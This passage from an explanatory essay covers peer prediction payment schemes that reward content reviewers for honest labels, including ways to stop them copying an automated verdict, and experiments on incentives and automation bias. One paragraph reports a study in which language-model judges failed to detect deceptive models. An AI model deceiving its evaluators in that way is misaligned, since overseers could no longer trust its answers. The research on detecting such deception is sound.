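| Dasgupta-Ghosh and correlated agreement | which answers are positively correlated | 0.065 | 0 |
| Determinant rule, divided by its largest possible scale | nothing | 0.001 | 0 |

### Similar posts, similar reviewers and independent errors

The rules that compare several posts depend on the assumption that posts look alike until someone examines them. Suppose half of the posts come from new accounts, where 90% are violating, and half from old accounts, where 10% are. A reviewer could answer "violating" for every new account and "fine" for every old one without reading any posts. She would match an honest peer on 74% of shared posts and score 0.24, more than the 0.18 she would earn by reporting what she saw. If both reviewers did this, they would match on every shared post and score 0.50.

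The platform can prevent this by taking the posts for the subtraction from the same type of account as the shared post, so that answering by account age scores zero. It has to match the posts in this way on every feature that reviewers could use as a shortcut. Shnayder and colleagues give examples as trivial as an essay's length or the colour of an image's top-left pixel. A verdict that every reviewer can see creates the same problem.

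Kong's rule also requires that the reviewers not communicate and that each follow the same strategy on every post. Kong argues that the second condition is reasonable if each reviewer receives the posts in her own random order.

Under correlated agreement, honesty remains best even when some reviewers are more accurate than others, as long as the same pairs of answers are positively correlated for every pair of reviewers. But a reviewer's pay depends on her peer's accuracy. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time earns 0.18 points per post with an equally accurate peer and 0.06 with one who is right 60% of the time. The platform can make pay fairer by comparing her with several peers. If reviewers differ so much that the signs of the correlations change from pair to pair, the platform can first group reviewers who answer alike. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback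 on Online Platforms* (2015) describes later work that combines this grouping with correlated agreement and needs fewer answers to estimate the signs.

Reviewers' errors most need to be independent when the platform uses the scores to judge accuracy. If two reviewers learned the same mistaken guideline and made identical errors, they would match on every post and could score 0.50, the same as two reviewers who were always right. Kong proves that average scores under the determinant rule rank people by the quality of their reports, but the proof assumes at least three people whose reports are informative and whose errors are independent given the truth.

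Reviewers can also lose points for recognising a violation that most of their peers miss. Suppose a post is violating because it contains a new slur, but 90% of reviewers don't recognise the slur. A reviewer who does would expect the answer "violating" to match a peer's 10% of the time on that post and 50% of the time on other posts, so giving it would lose her 0.40 points. Answering "fine" would gain her 0.40. Paying reviewers by comparison with peers can therefore keep the arbiter's blind spots from affecting their pay, but still give them a reason to hide what they know when their peers share a blind spot. The platform would need trusted answers to find such posts.

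All of these rules also assume that reviewers care only about their pay. As Shnayder and colleagues note, the rules don't cover a diner who rates a restaurant highly to bring it more business. They don't cover a moderator who wants a political opponent's posts removed, either.

### How noisy the payments are

The guarantees so far apply to average payments. With 100 posts, a platform can reduce the noise in correlated agreement by comparing each shared post with all the others. An honest reviewer in the running example would then average 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.047. If the platform pays just enough to cover $10 of effort, she earns $10 on average, with a standard deviation of about $2.60.

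She can accept that variation if she cares only about the average. But platforms often turn scores into outcomes such as a bonus for passing a threshold or dismissal for a very low score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, show that honesty may then no longer be the best strategy.

In one of their examples, two reviewers label two posts under correlated agreement, and each post also serves as the comparison for the other. A reviewer gets the worst possible score, −1, only if her two labels differ and her peer gives the opposite label on both posts. In the running example, this happens to an honest reviewer about 5% of the time. It never happens to someone who always answers "fine", so a reviewer who would lose her job for scoring −1 is safest giving that answer without looking at the posts.

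A bonus for a very high score can cause the opposite problem. The *peer truth serum*, another rule that Zhang and colleagues examine, pays for agreement in inverse proportion to how common the answer is. If 10% of posts are violating, agreeing on "violating" earns 3.85 points and agreeing on "fine" earns 1.35. Honest reviewers earn more on average, but they earn the 3.85 points on only 10% of posts, while a reviewer who always answers "violating" earns them on 26%.

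Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, *stochastically dominant truthfulness*. If her peer is honest, an honest reviewer must be at least as likely to score at or above any given threshold as she would be with any other strategy. Honesty is then her best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, including one with a threshold, even if she dislikes risk. They find that none of the existing rules they examine gives this guarantee without strong assumptions about how people's signals are related.

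One remedy is to turn the score into a lottery ticket. Correlated agreement scores run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.18 could become a 59% chance of winning a fixed prize, compared with 50% for a score of zero. With only two possible outcomes, the reviewer can benefit only by raising her chance of winning, which honesty does. But a single draw makes her pay depend mostly on luck. The platform can reduce the role of luck by dividing the 100 posts into 50 pairs, scoring each pair separately and giving her one ticket per pair.

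For yes-or-no labels, Zhang and colleagues propose a less noisy rule, *enforced agreement*. The requester decides in advance how many of a reviewer's labels will count as "violating", such as 50 out of 100. If she reports only 40, he randomly picks ten of her "fine" labels and changes them to "violating" before counting how often she matches her peer. She can't gain by giving the common answer too often, because he would change the extra labels. The rule has the stronger guarantee if a peer is more likely to give each answer when the reviewer sees it herself than when she sees the other.

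The table shows how well each method separates an honest reviewer from one who judges without looking, based on 100 posts in the running example. The last column is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the honest reviewer's score.

| Method | Honest whatever the form of payment? | Honest average | Average without looking | Difference in standard deviations |
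|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement, all comparisons | no | 0.18 | 0 | 3.9 |
| One lottery ticket | yes | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Fifty lottery tickets | yes | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Enforced agreement, half "violating" | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

Enforced agreement is almost as precise as ordinary correlated agreement here. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items, using error patterns from real labels of chemical compounds. The platform needed the smallest budget for a given level of effort when it combined enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above a threshold. The simulated workers responded to payments exactly as the theory assumes, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

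Enforced agreement generally loses the stronger guarantee when there are three or more possible answers. The guarantee also does not cover contests in which the platform pays the highest-ranked reviewers. Scores depend on other people's answers, so a reviewer might improve her rank by changing how her score correlates with other reviewers' scores, even if this lowers her chance of a high score.

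## Removing the reward for copying the arbiter

Peer prediction doesn't use the arbiter's verdict to calculate payments, but reviewers who can see the verdict can still copy it. Under correlated agreement, two honest reviewers average 0.18 points per ordinary post. Two reviewers who copy the verdict match on every shared post and on half of the comparisons across posts, so they average 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 points without reading the posts.

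They don't have to arrange this. A reviewer who copies the verdict when her peer is honest matches him on 74% of ordinary posts and scores 0.24, which is also more than she would earn by being honest. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium on ordinary posts once reviewers can see the verdict. On blind-spot posts, a copier with an honest peer scores only 0.105, but two copiers still score 0.35.

### Why adding peer prediction can require more spot checks

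Gao and colleagues show that the problem arises with any signal that reviewers share and can observe with little effort. Students grading essays can see the length and the spelling mistakes, and diners can judge a restaurant by its decor. In a summary of the same work, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) concede that a large class might not settle on one superficial feature, but argue that students who combined several could still arrive at similar grades. Reviewers who all see the same verdict can coordinate much more easily.

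The proof covers payment rules that use only people's reports and don't require the requester to know how their signals are distributed. Suppose such a rule pays people at least as much for reporting one kind of signal, A, as for reporting another kind, B. In a task where A takes no effort and B does, everyone is better off reporting A, even if the requester wanted B. The requester can't correct this from the reports alone, because nothing in them shows which signal took effort. So no rule of this kind can make honesty the best-paid arrangement in every setting.

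Spot checks can break the tie because a trusted answer is related to the careful signal. Gao and colleagues compare their simple scheme, which pays a constant amount for unchecked answers, with one that pays for those answers by peer prediction. They prove that the peer prediction scheme needs at least as many checks as the simple one under every applicable peer prediction rule they knew of, even though it uses more information.

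For example, suppose reviewers can't see the verdict but could all answer "violating" whenever the account name begins with a letter from A to M. Assume that half of the posts come from such accounts and that the name is unrelated to whether a post violates the rules. If the platform pays a $6.67 bonus for each checked answer that is correct, checking 5% of answers is just enough to make it worthwhile to examine a post when the effort costs a reviewer 10 cents. Now suppose the platform also pays for unchecked answers by correlated agreement, at 56 cents per point. If everyone is honest, each reviewer earns about 26 cents per post after the cost of effort. If everyone uses the account name, each earns 43 cents. The platform would have to check about 12.8% of answers before everyone earned more by being honest together, and about 16.6% before a single reviewer would want to stop using the account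 name while her peers continued.

The result depends on the standard Gao and colleagues set for peer prediction, that honesty must reward everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium. In this example, honesty is already an equilibrium without any checks, so a requester who trusted his reviewers not to coordinate on account names would reach a different conclusion. The comparison also counts only the number of checks and ignores the total reward, so it is better suited to a class that awards marks than to a platform that pays money.

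### Comparing only posts with the same verdict

Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the requester can't tell the cheap signal from the careful one. A requester with an arbiter often can, because he holds the verdict himself. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues use this to change correlated agreement so that copying earns nothing. Their method, *conditioned correlated agreement*, works as follows:

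1. The requester obtains the arbiter's verdict on each post and sorts the posts by verdict.
2. Within each group, he works out which pairs of labels count as a match, in the same way as for ordinary correlated agreement. In the running example, only identical labels do.
3. He picks a post that two reviewers both labelled and adds a point if their labels match.
4. He picks another post with the same verdict and subtracts a point if the reviewer's label on the first post matches her peer's label on this one.
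5. He averages the results within each group, then weights the groups by how common each verdict is.

If both reviewers copy the arbiter, every label in a group is the same. Their labels match on the same post and across posts, so the point gained for the first match cancels the point lost for the second. A reviewer who contradicts every verdict also scores zero, as does one who copies when the peer is honest.

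Honest reviewers still earn something, because their labels are correlated even among posts with the same verdict. In the group of ordinary posts with the verdict "violating", 90% are violating, and each honest reviewer labels 74% of the group "violating". Two honest reviewers give the same label 68% of the time when they review the same post, and 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time when they review different posts from the group. The difference is 0.065, and it is the same for posts with the verdict "fine".

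| Pair of reviewers | Ordinary, all posts compared | Ordinary, same verdict only | Blind spot, all posts compared | Blind spot, same verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both honest | 0.18 | 0.065 | 0.18 | 0.148 |
| one copies, one is honest | 0.24 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |
| both copy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Answering honestly earns the reviewer the most here, even though she can see the verdict. Suppose the verdict on an ordinary post is "violating" and she sees no violation. She still thinks the post is 69% likely to be violating, but her peer will say "fine" 38% of the time on this post, compared with 26% on posts with that verdict in general. Answering "fine" therefore earns her an average of 0.12 points, and answering "violating" loses her the same amount.

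The reward for honesty shrinks as the arbiter improves, because fewer posts in each group differ from the rest. If the arbiter were right on 99% of ordinary posts, two honest reviewers would average only 0.007 points. To cover 10 cents of effort, the platform would have to pay more than $14 per point, compared with $1.54 when the arbiter is right 90% of the time and 56 cents under ordinary correlated agreement. The smaller reward is partly reasonable, since a reviewer who is right 80% of the time adds little to a nearly perfect arbiter, but the few mistakes she could catch may be serious.

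Honest reviewers' scores also become harder to distinguish from copiers' scores. Over 100 ordinary posts, an honest reviewer's conditioned score averages 0.065 with a standard deviation of about 0.042, so about one honest reviewer in 16 would score below zero, which is a copier's score. With the 99% arbiter, the platform would need about 5,300 posts per reviewer to separate honest reviewers from copiers equally well.

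These figures treat ordinary and blind-spot posts separately. Suppose instead that the platform doesn't know about the blind spot, which contains one post in ten, and groups together all posts with the verdict "fine". If her peers are honest, a reviewer who recognises a blind-spot post and sees a violation earns an average of 0.34 points for saying so, so she has a strong reason to reveal what payment for agreement would lead her to hide. But she has almost no reason to examine the post, because she can choose a label just by recognising what kind of post it is. Labelling every blind-spot post "violating" without reading it would earn her 0.147 points on average, and reading it would raise this only to 0.151. A cluster of "violating" labels would alert the platform to the blind spot, and it could then score those posts separately.

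### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues allow for the possibility that the requester's verdict differs from the ones the reviewers saw. Their main theorem makes two assumptions about this:

- Once the requester's verdict is known, a reviewer's cheap signal says almost nothing more about the truth.
- Once the truth and the requester's verdict are known, two reviewers' cheap signals say almost nothing more about each other.

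If both hold exactly, no use of the cheap signals earns more than honesty, even if reviewers examine the item and then mix the two signals. If they hold only approximately, cheating can gain at most

(ε + ε₁ + ε₂)n² + (ε₁ + ε₂)n³

where n is the number of possible answers. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ measure how far each reviewer's cheap signal departs from the first assumption, and ε measures how far the pair departs from the second. This bound is loose. With two answers and a departure of just 0.01 in each term, it allows a gain of 0.28, more than four times the honest score of 0.065 on ordinary posts.

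The paper offers a weaker condition for what it calls naive strategies. A reviewer who uses one reports honestly on some items and guesses or copies on the rest, regardless of what she saw. Honesty then pays best if, among items that got the same verdict from the requester, two honest reports are more closely related than two copied reports, or than one copied and one honest report. Copied reports no longer have to be nearly unrelated to each other.

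The paper gives a counterexample to show that the stronger assumptions are needed to prevent more elaborate cheating. In one version, two honest reviewers match on 90% of items and score 0.28. If each instead answers 0 only when her careful and cheap signals are both 0, they match on every item and score 0.32.

But this example violates the paper's assumption that a reviewer's careful and cheap signals are related only through the truth, because one reviewer never gets a careful 0 together with a cheap 1, whatever the truth is. For a case that fits the model, suppose both reviewers in the running example copy a second program that is right on 90% of ordinary posts and makes its mistakes independently of the arbiter's. When scores are conditioned on the arbiter's verdict, these reviewers score 0.30, while honest reviewers score 0.065. So the method does need the requester's verdict to account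 for most of what the copied answers have in common.

### Tests with simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two sets of human labels. In the first, workers on Mechanical Turk had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the second, two ordinary labellers and two experts had chosen the answer they preferred in each of 10,461 pairs of language-model answers. The researchers then had five language models label the same items three times each.

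The strong assumptions failed because two answers from the same model usually remained related after conditioning on a third answer from that model. The weaker condition held in 99 of 100 comparisons across the four labelling questions, meaning that two human labels were more closely related than two model labels, provided the requester's sample came from the same model as at least one of those model labels. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference labels.

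They then replaced some real workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied a language model, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label nearly every time. The researchers measured how well each scoring method separated cheaters from the remaining workers using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

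| Labels, with cheaters copying GPT-4 | Ordinary correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| hateful | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| offensive | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| toxic | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| preferred answer | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The large improvement on preference labels came in the one case where the weaker condition had failed. The two results are consistent because at most a fifth of the simulated crowd copied a model. The scoring method therefore mostly compared copiers with real workers, and the paper found that a copied label and a human label were less closely related than two human labels. Catching a minority of copiers is easier than ensuring that honesty pays better than copying when everyone might copy.

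When the cheaters copied one of the other four models, an older method did as well as conditioned correlated agreement or better on the preference labels. The older method estimates each worker's error rates and the true answers together, without using the requester's sample. When the cheaters copied Microsoft's Phi model, for example, its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.93 for conditioned correlated agreement. Zhang and colleagues claim that their method is robust, not that it always gives the best result. In the worst tenth of their trials with GPT-4 cheaters on preference labels, their method's AUC was at or below 0.77, while the ordinary rule's was at or below 0.43, which is worse than chance.

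The requester doesn't need a verdict on every item. Sampling half the items was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all of the settings tested.

These results only concern detecting cheaters. The cheaters were simulated and the real workers hadn't been paid under this rule, so nobody in the test was responding to the payment. The five models are also old. The method depends on people sharing something that the model lacks, and there may be less of that with newer models. The paper warns that if programs clearly surpassed people, the method could reward people for agreeing on mistakes.

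### When reviewers use a different answer

The platform is in the best position when it shows reviewers the verdict and records what it showed. All reviewers then have the same low-effort signal as the requester, so both of the strong assumptions hold exactly for that signal. The failures in Zhang and colleagues' data arose because each copier got a separate answer from a model whose answers vary from run to run.

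Small variations between runs of a language model can make copying score higher than honest reviewing. Suppose the model's usual answer is right on 90% of ordinary posts, but a run gives a different answer 5% of the time. If two reviewers and the requester each use a separate run, two copiers score 0.077 and two honest reviewers score 0.087. The platform would have to pay more than $10 per point for both reviewers to gain more from careful work than from copying. If runs differed from the usual answer 10% of the time, copiers would score 0.115 and honest reviewers 0.106. A platform that can't record the exact answer could run the model several times and condition on its most common answer.

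Reviewers may also consult a program that the platform doesn't run. When several programs are likely, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing a reviewer's score separately for each one and keeping the lowest. A copier scores poorly when the requester conditions on the program she copied, while an honest reviewer should score reasonably well under all of them. They tested this method with cheaters who chose at random between two models, both known to the requester, and it remained the most robust of the methods compared.

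Reviewers could still get around the method by coordinating. If two reviewers copied one program for short posts and another for long ones, they would score 0.16 under either program in the running example, well above the 0.065 that honest reviewers would score. The method also can't remove a shortcut that the requester hasn't thought of. Two reviewers who based their answers on the account name would score 0.50 with or without conditioning. If every cheater used a different program, though, their answers would be less closely related, and ordinary methods could detect them more easily.

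The verdict can also sway the judgment of a reviewer who does examine the post. Suppose that on 30% of ordinary posts, two otherwise honest reviewers adopt the verdict without noticing. Conditioning removes that part of their answers, and their average score falls from 0.065 to 0.032. The payment still favours their remaining independent judgment, but it can't restore what they lost. A reviewer who doesn't know that the verdict has influenced her can't respond to the incentive.

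The rule also pays nothing to a reviewer who honestly reports her best guess after taking the verdict into account. On ordinary posts, that guess is always the verdict, so she earns the same as someone who never looked at the post. A platform that uses this rule should therefore ask the reviewer what she saw herself and combine her answer with the verdict afterwards. It is easier for her to report only what she saw if she answers before seeing the verdict, and conditioning then protects the platform if she has learned the verdict some other way.

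### Written judgments

A written review can contain more information than any label, but it is also easy to produce with a language model. Lu and colleagues developed one rule that pays a reviewer for helping a language model predict another reviewer's text. Their second rule pays only for how much more her text helps than a synopsis of the item, such as a paper's abstract.

For example, suppose another reviewer criticises a paper for its small sample. A language model might give that criticism a probability of 5% if it knows nothing about the paper, 20% after reading the abstract, and 40% after also reading the first reviewer's text. If the payment is the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises, the first reviewer earns log(40/5) = 2.08 under the first rule and log(40/20) = 0.69 under the second. A reviewer who only restated the abstract would earn log(20/5) = 1.39 under the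 first rule and nothing under the second, which is 0.69 less than the first reviewer in both cases.

Lu and colleagues test two ways of obtaining the predictions. The first uses the probability that a language model assigns to each successive word of the other review. The second breaks that review into separate judgments and uses a language model to estimate how likely each one is. They have a model rephrase and summarise the reviews beforehand, because otherwise two reviewers who write in the same style could predict each other's wording without sharing any opinion about the paper. They prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, working hard and reporting honestly is approximately an equilibrium under both rules.

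The researchers tested the first rule on Yelp customer reviews and on reviews from the machine learning conference ICLR. They removed information from the reviews in three ways, and average scores fell each time in both sets. On the ICLR reviews, the synopsis rule ranked human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews in the same order as the first rule, but penalised the machine-written ones more.

In the comparisons with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a language model wrote only one review in each pair. If both reviewers used the same model, their reviews would probably share opinions about the paper as well as facts from the abstract. Conditioning on the abstract removes the shared facts but not the shared opinions.

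Zhang and colleagues tried removing those opinions too, by conditioning on a machine-written review that the requester generates. GPT-4 turned each review into 19 numbers, one for each aspect of a paper, such as novelty or clarity, with 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 if the review didn't mention that aspect. The method then removes the part of each reviewer's list that points in the same direction as the machine-written review's list, and compares what is left. Suppose the machine-written review only praises the clarity, while two reviewers each praise the clarity and criticise the experiments. After the removal, the two reviewers still agree about the experiments, but someone who had copied the machine-written review would have nothing left to compare.

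On 500 ICLR papers, this method detected simulated cheaters better than comparing the reviews directly. Zhang and colleagues call it a heuristic that their theorem doesn't cover, and they see a lot of room for improvement, partly because human reviewers often disagree.

### Paying more for costlier information

A requester may not have the low-effort signal to condition on. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes getting it from the reviewers. The method assumes that people who do more work also know what people who do less would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa, and those who know that it is Maine can still predict that guess. Similarly, a grader who has read an essay carefully also knows what grade its spelling alone would suggest.

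Each grader may therefore report several answers, such as one based on length, one based on writing style and one based on quality. The requester pays for each answer separately, and pays for the quality answer only to the extent that it adds information the other two don't.

Kong and Schoenebeck work through an example with ten graders. Good essays are well written 80% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. Graders always agree about length, judge the writing correctly 90% of the time and judge the quality correctly 70% of the time. The table shows how much one grader's answers reveal about another's, measured in nats. A fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats of information.

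| What the grader reports | About all of the other grader's answers | About the other's quality judgment, beyond length and style |
|---|---|---|
| length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| length and style | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| length, style and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

If the requester paid for everything in the first column at one rate, judging the quality would raise a grader's pay by only about 1%. Judging the quality nearly triples the amount in the second column.

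The requester can then pay a much higher rate for what he wants most. In the example, judging quality takes two of the graders 5 units of effort and the other eight 10 units. The cheapest way to make the work worthwhile for the first two is to set a rate of about 0.56 for information about style, 424 for information about quality, and almost nothing for length. Each of these two then earns about 5 units, which just covers the effort. The other eight couldn't earn enough to cover their effort whatever they reported, so they do best not to grade.

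A rate of 424 also magnifies mistakes. If the requester's estimate of the quality information were off by 0.001, a grader's pay would change by about 0.42 units, or 8%. The requester has to make these estimates from the reports, so he may need many essays before the payments become reliable.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the requester could measure the information exactly, a grader could never gain by misreporting what she had learned, whatever the others did. With suitable rates of pay, each grader would also choose the level of effort that suits her, given how hard she finds the work, provided that at least two people find the most demanding work worthwhile. They also give versions of the scheme that estimate the information from actual reports. One needs only a few items, but the requester must know which signals take little effort to obtain and which take a lot. With another, the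 requester can work this out from the reports but needs many items.

Kong and Schoenebeck's version for a few items compares answers about quality only among essays that share easily checked features, such as having no typing errors. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea but had the requester supply the easily checked information. A platform that doesn't know which program its reviewers consult could instead ask them to report the program's answer alongside their own. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's rule, reporting it honestly never lowers a reviewer's pay, but a workplace ban on such programs would still give her a reason to hide it.

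In 2026, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applied peer prediction to language models themselves. Without needing known correct answers, the method scores a model's answers by how well they and other models' answers predict one another, and uses the scores to evaluate and train models. The paper reports that a language model acting as judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked with a size difference of more than a hundredfold. But models trained on similar data may share mistakes, as reviewers who copy the same program do, and peer prediction would then reward those mistakes too.

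## Testing a scheme on real people

The proofs behind these payment rules assume that people understand the rules, want as much money as possible and expect others to be honest. Experiments show that many people don't fit these assumptions, and that the explanation of a payment can matter as much as the payment.

### Payments that depend on other people's answers

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) asked online workers to classify the content of a website and varied how they described the incentives. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports that schemes based on agreement between workers did best, and that the researchers concluded that thinking about other people's answers made workers more objective. One of the schemes described to workers was the Bayesian truth serum. They could hardly have calculated its payments, so they were probably responding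 to the idea behind it. Prompting workers to think about other people's answers could backfire where a program also gives a verdict, because the program's answer may be the easiest one to predict.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people find the uninformative equilibria of peer prediction. Nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk played a Halloween game, most of them in groups of three or four. Each group visited one of two equally likely houses. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received a sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid her according to her claim and the others' claims. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds, and players could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

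Under the first payment rule, a player earned $1.50 if she and a randomly chosen peer both claimed M&M's, and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. If their claims differed, she earned $0.30 or less. Honest groups would have averaged $0.91 per round. By the last round, all players claimed M&M's in about 46% of games and were all honest in only about 5%.

The researchers then paid $1.50 for either kind of match, hoping to make it harder for players to settle on one claim. In 36% of games, everyone settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet. Two more complicated rules based each payment on three peers' claims. One removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim, and the other cut the payment for unanimous claims to $0.15, compared with an average of $0.50 for honesty. Few groups settled on a single claim under these rules, but no game ended with everyone honest.

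When players instead received a flat $0.90 per round, two-thirds were honest throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically.

The experiment favoured flat pay in some ways. Players could see their sweet without any effort, so flat pay couldn't make them careless, but it could make a reviewer careless about reading a post. The players on flat pay also played alone, so some of their honesty may have come from having no other players to watch. The experiment did not test correlated agreement. Under that rule, a group that always claimed M&M's would have scored zero, and an honest group would have averaged 0.125 points.

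The result is still a reason for a platform not to show reviewers what their peers answered or which label has been earning the most, because players in the candy game used this information to coordinate.

### A planted hint

Faltings and colleagues tested whether payment can counter a misleading hint, which is closer to the situation where people can see the arbiter's verdict. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. Some workers first read that images in earlier data had contained an average of 60 devices, others read the same hint with the correct count of 34, and others got no hint.

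The researchers also varied the payment. Some workers got a flat five cents. Others got one cent plus a bonus for giving "a reasonable count", a bonus for coming within one of another worker's count, or a bonus set by a simplified Bayesian truth serum. Another scheme, based on the peer truth serum, paid one cent for matching another worker's count if it was near the current average and six cents if it wasn't. The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34.

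| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat five cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for "a reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Larger bonus for matching away from the average | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the false hint, the larger bonus for surprising matches reduced the error by about 85% compared with flat pay. Its advantage over the ordinary matching bonus wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

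These comparisons are weaker than they look because the researchers didn't assign workers to payments at random. They offered one version at a time, in batches of 50 tasks, so different kinds of workers may have taken different versions. A flat payment of one cent gave workers no more reason to be accurate than a flat five cents did, yet with the hint of 60, the error was 2.84 under the one-cent payment, about half the error under the five-cent payment. Differences between batches could therefore explain much of the improvement.

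The Bayesian truth serum did worst both with no hint and with the false hint. Under it, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments, and 78% thought the instructions were clear, compared with 95%. It has worked better elsewhere. Gao and colleagues cite a survey in which psychologists admitted to a larger number of questionable research practices with the truth serum than without it.

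The most useful part of the experiment for a requester may be how the researchers explained the peer truth serum. They replaced its formula with two payment amounts, which workers could understand without any theory. A platform could similarly tell reviewers that a correct answer against the verdict earns four times as much as a correct answer that agrees with it. But Faltings and colleagues had to know where the bias was before they could write their version. When the hint was correct, their rule paid workers six times as much for agreeing on a wrong number as for agreeing on the right one, although workers don't seem to have taken advantage of this.

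### When explaining a proper scoring rule makes people less truthful

With proper scoring rules, people don't have to guess what their peers will say, but they still have to believe that honesty pays. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, which turns a quadratic score into a chance of winning a prize, so that people's dislike of risk shouldn't affect their answers.

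Students at the University of Pittsburgh stated the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn instead of a blue one. The instructions gave them the true probability, so the researchers knew what an honest answer was. Each student's chance of winning $8 equalled her quadratic score. When the true probability was 80%, a student who stated 80% had a 96% chance of winning if the urn was red and a 36% chance if it was blue, which made her overall chance 84%.

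Stating 70% instead would lower her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn was red, but raise it from 36% to 51% if the urn was blue. Because the red urn is four times as likely as the blue one, her overall chance falls to 83%, which costs her an average of only 8 cents. A student who looks only at the two changes may think 70% is the better answer, because the gain is three times the loss.

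The researchers gave different groups different amounts of information about these payments:

- One group learned that honesty gave the best chance of winning, and saw the exact chances for each answer they considered. They often gave false answers, usually too close to 50%.
- A second group saw the same numbers and also had a calculator for working out the overall chance of winning. They gave fewer false answers and no longer leaned toward 50%, but false answers were still common.
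- A third group didn't see the numbers. They gave far fewer false answers, with no lean in either direction.
- A fourth group saw the numbers only in the feedback after each round. They started out as truthful as the third group, but by the end gave as many false answers as the first.

An earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), reports that more than 40% of answers were false when the researchers explained the incentives in full, and that only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed that answers leaned toward 50%, but it reanalysed the original data, so it doesn't show whether other people would respond the same way.

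Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs, gave students the probability of red, and asked them to choose between the pairs of winning chances. Most didn't choose the pair that gave them the best overall chance, so the payments themselves led people away from the honest answer.

A short explanation is therefore probably best for reviewers. A platform can tell them that stating their true probability earns the most on average, and give the full table to anyone who asks. Showing a score after every post would defeat the purpose of the short explanation, because reviewers would learn the table's numbers from the feedback. The platform could report scores for whole batches instead.

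A platform may also not need the rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared such rules with asking people online without paying them for accuracy. The rules didn't always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages. But the people in these experiments already had the information they were reporting. A reviewer who has to examine a post first may still need a reason to do so.

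### Following a program without being paid to

People also follow programs even when they gain nothing by it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information. A requester who sees reviewers copying the verdict might therefore blame the payment when the cause is trust in the program, or the other way round.

Skitka's *Automation*, an older report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who took part for course credit. They used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a monitoring program that told them when to respond to an event. They knew that the program could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

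The program stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students with the program missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the program gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction. The students guessed that the program was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so they weren't following it out of a belief that it was nearly perfect. Many were probably busy with the joystick and didn't check the gauges. Even so, students with the program handled 88.7 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

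Researchers hoped that making people accountable for their decisions would reduce automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and, as the title suggests, reported that it helped. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots accountable on airline-style flights in a simulator, the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. The researchers then compared pilots who felt accountable anyway with those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show whether a manager could make pilots feel accountable.

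*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows how strong the effect can be with advice that resembles today's. In the study, 348 people in Japan each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. Everyone who finished received $5.50, so nobody earned more by agreeing with a program.

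Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five programs, and then gave a final answer. Each program was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned each tree's reasons into a short explanation. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

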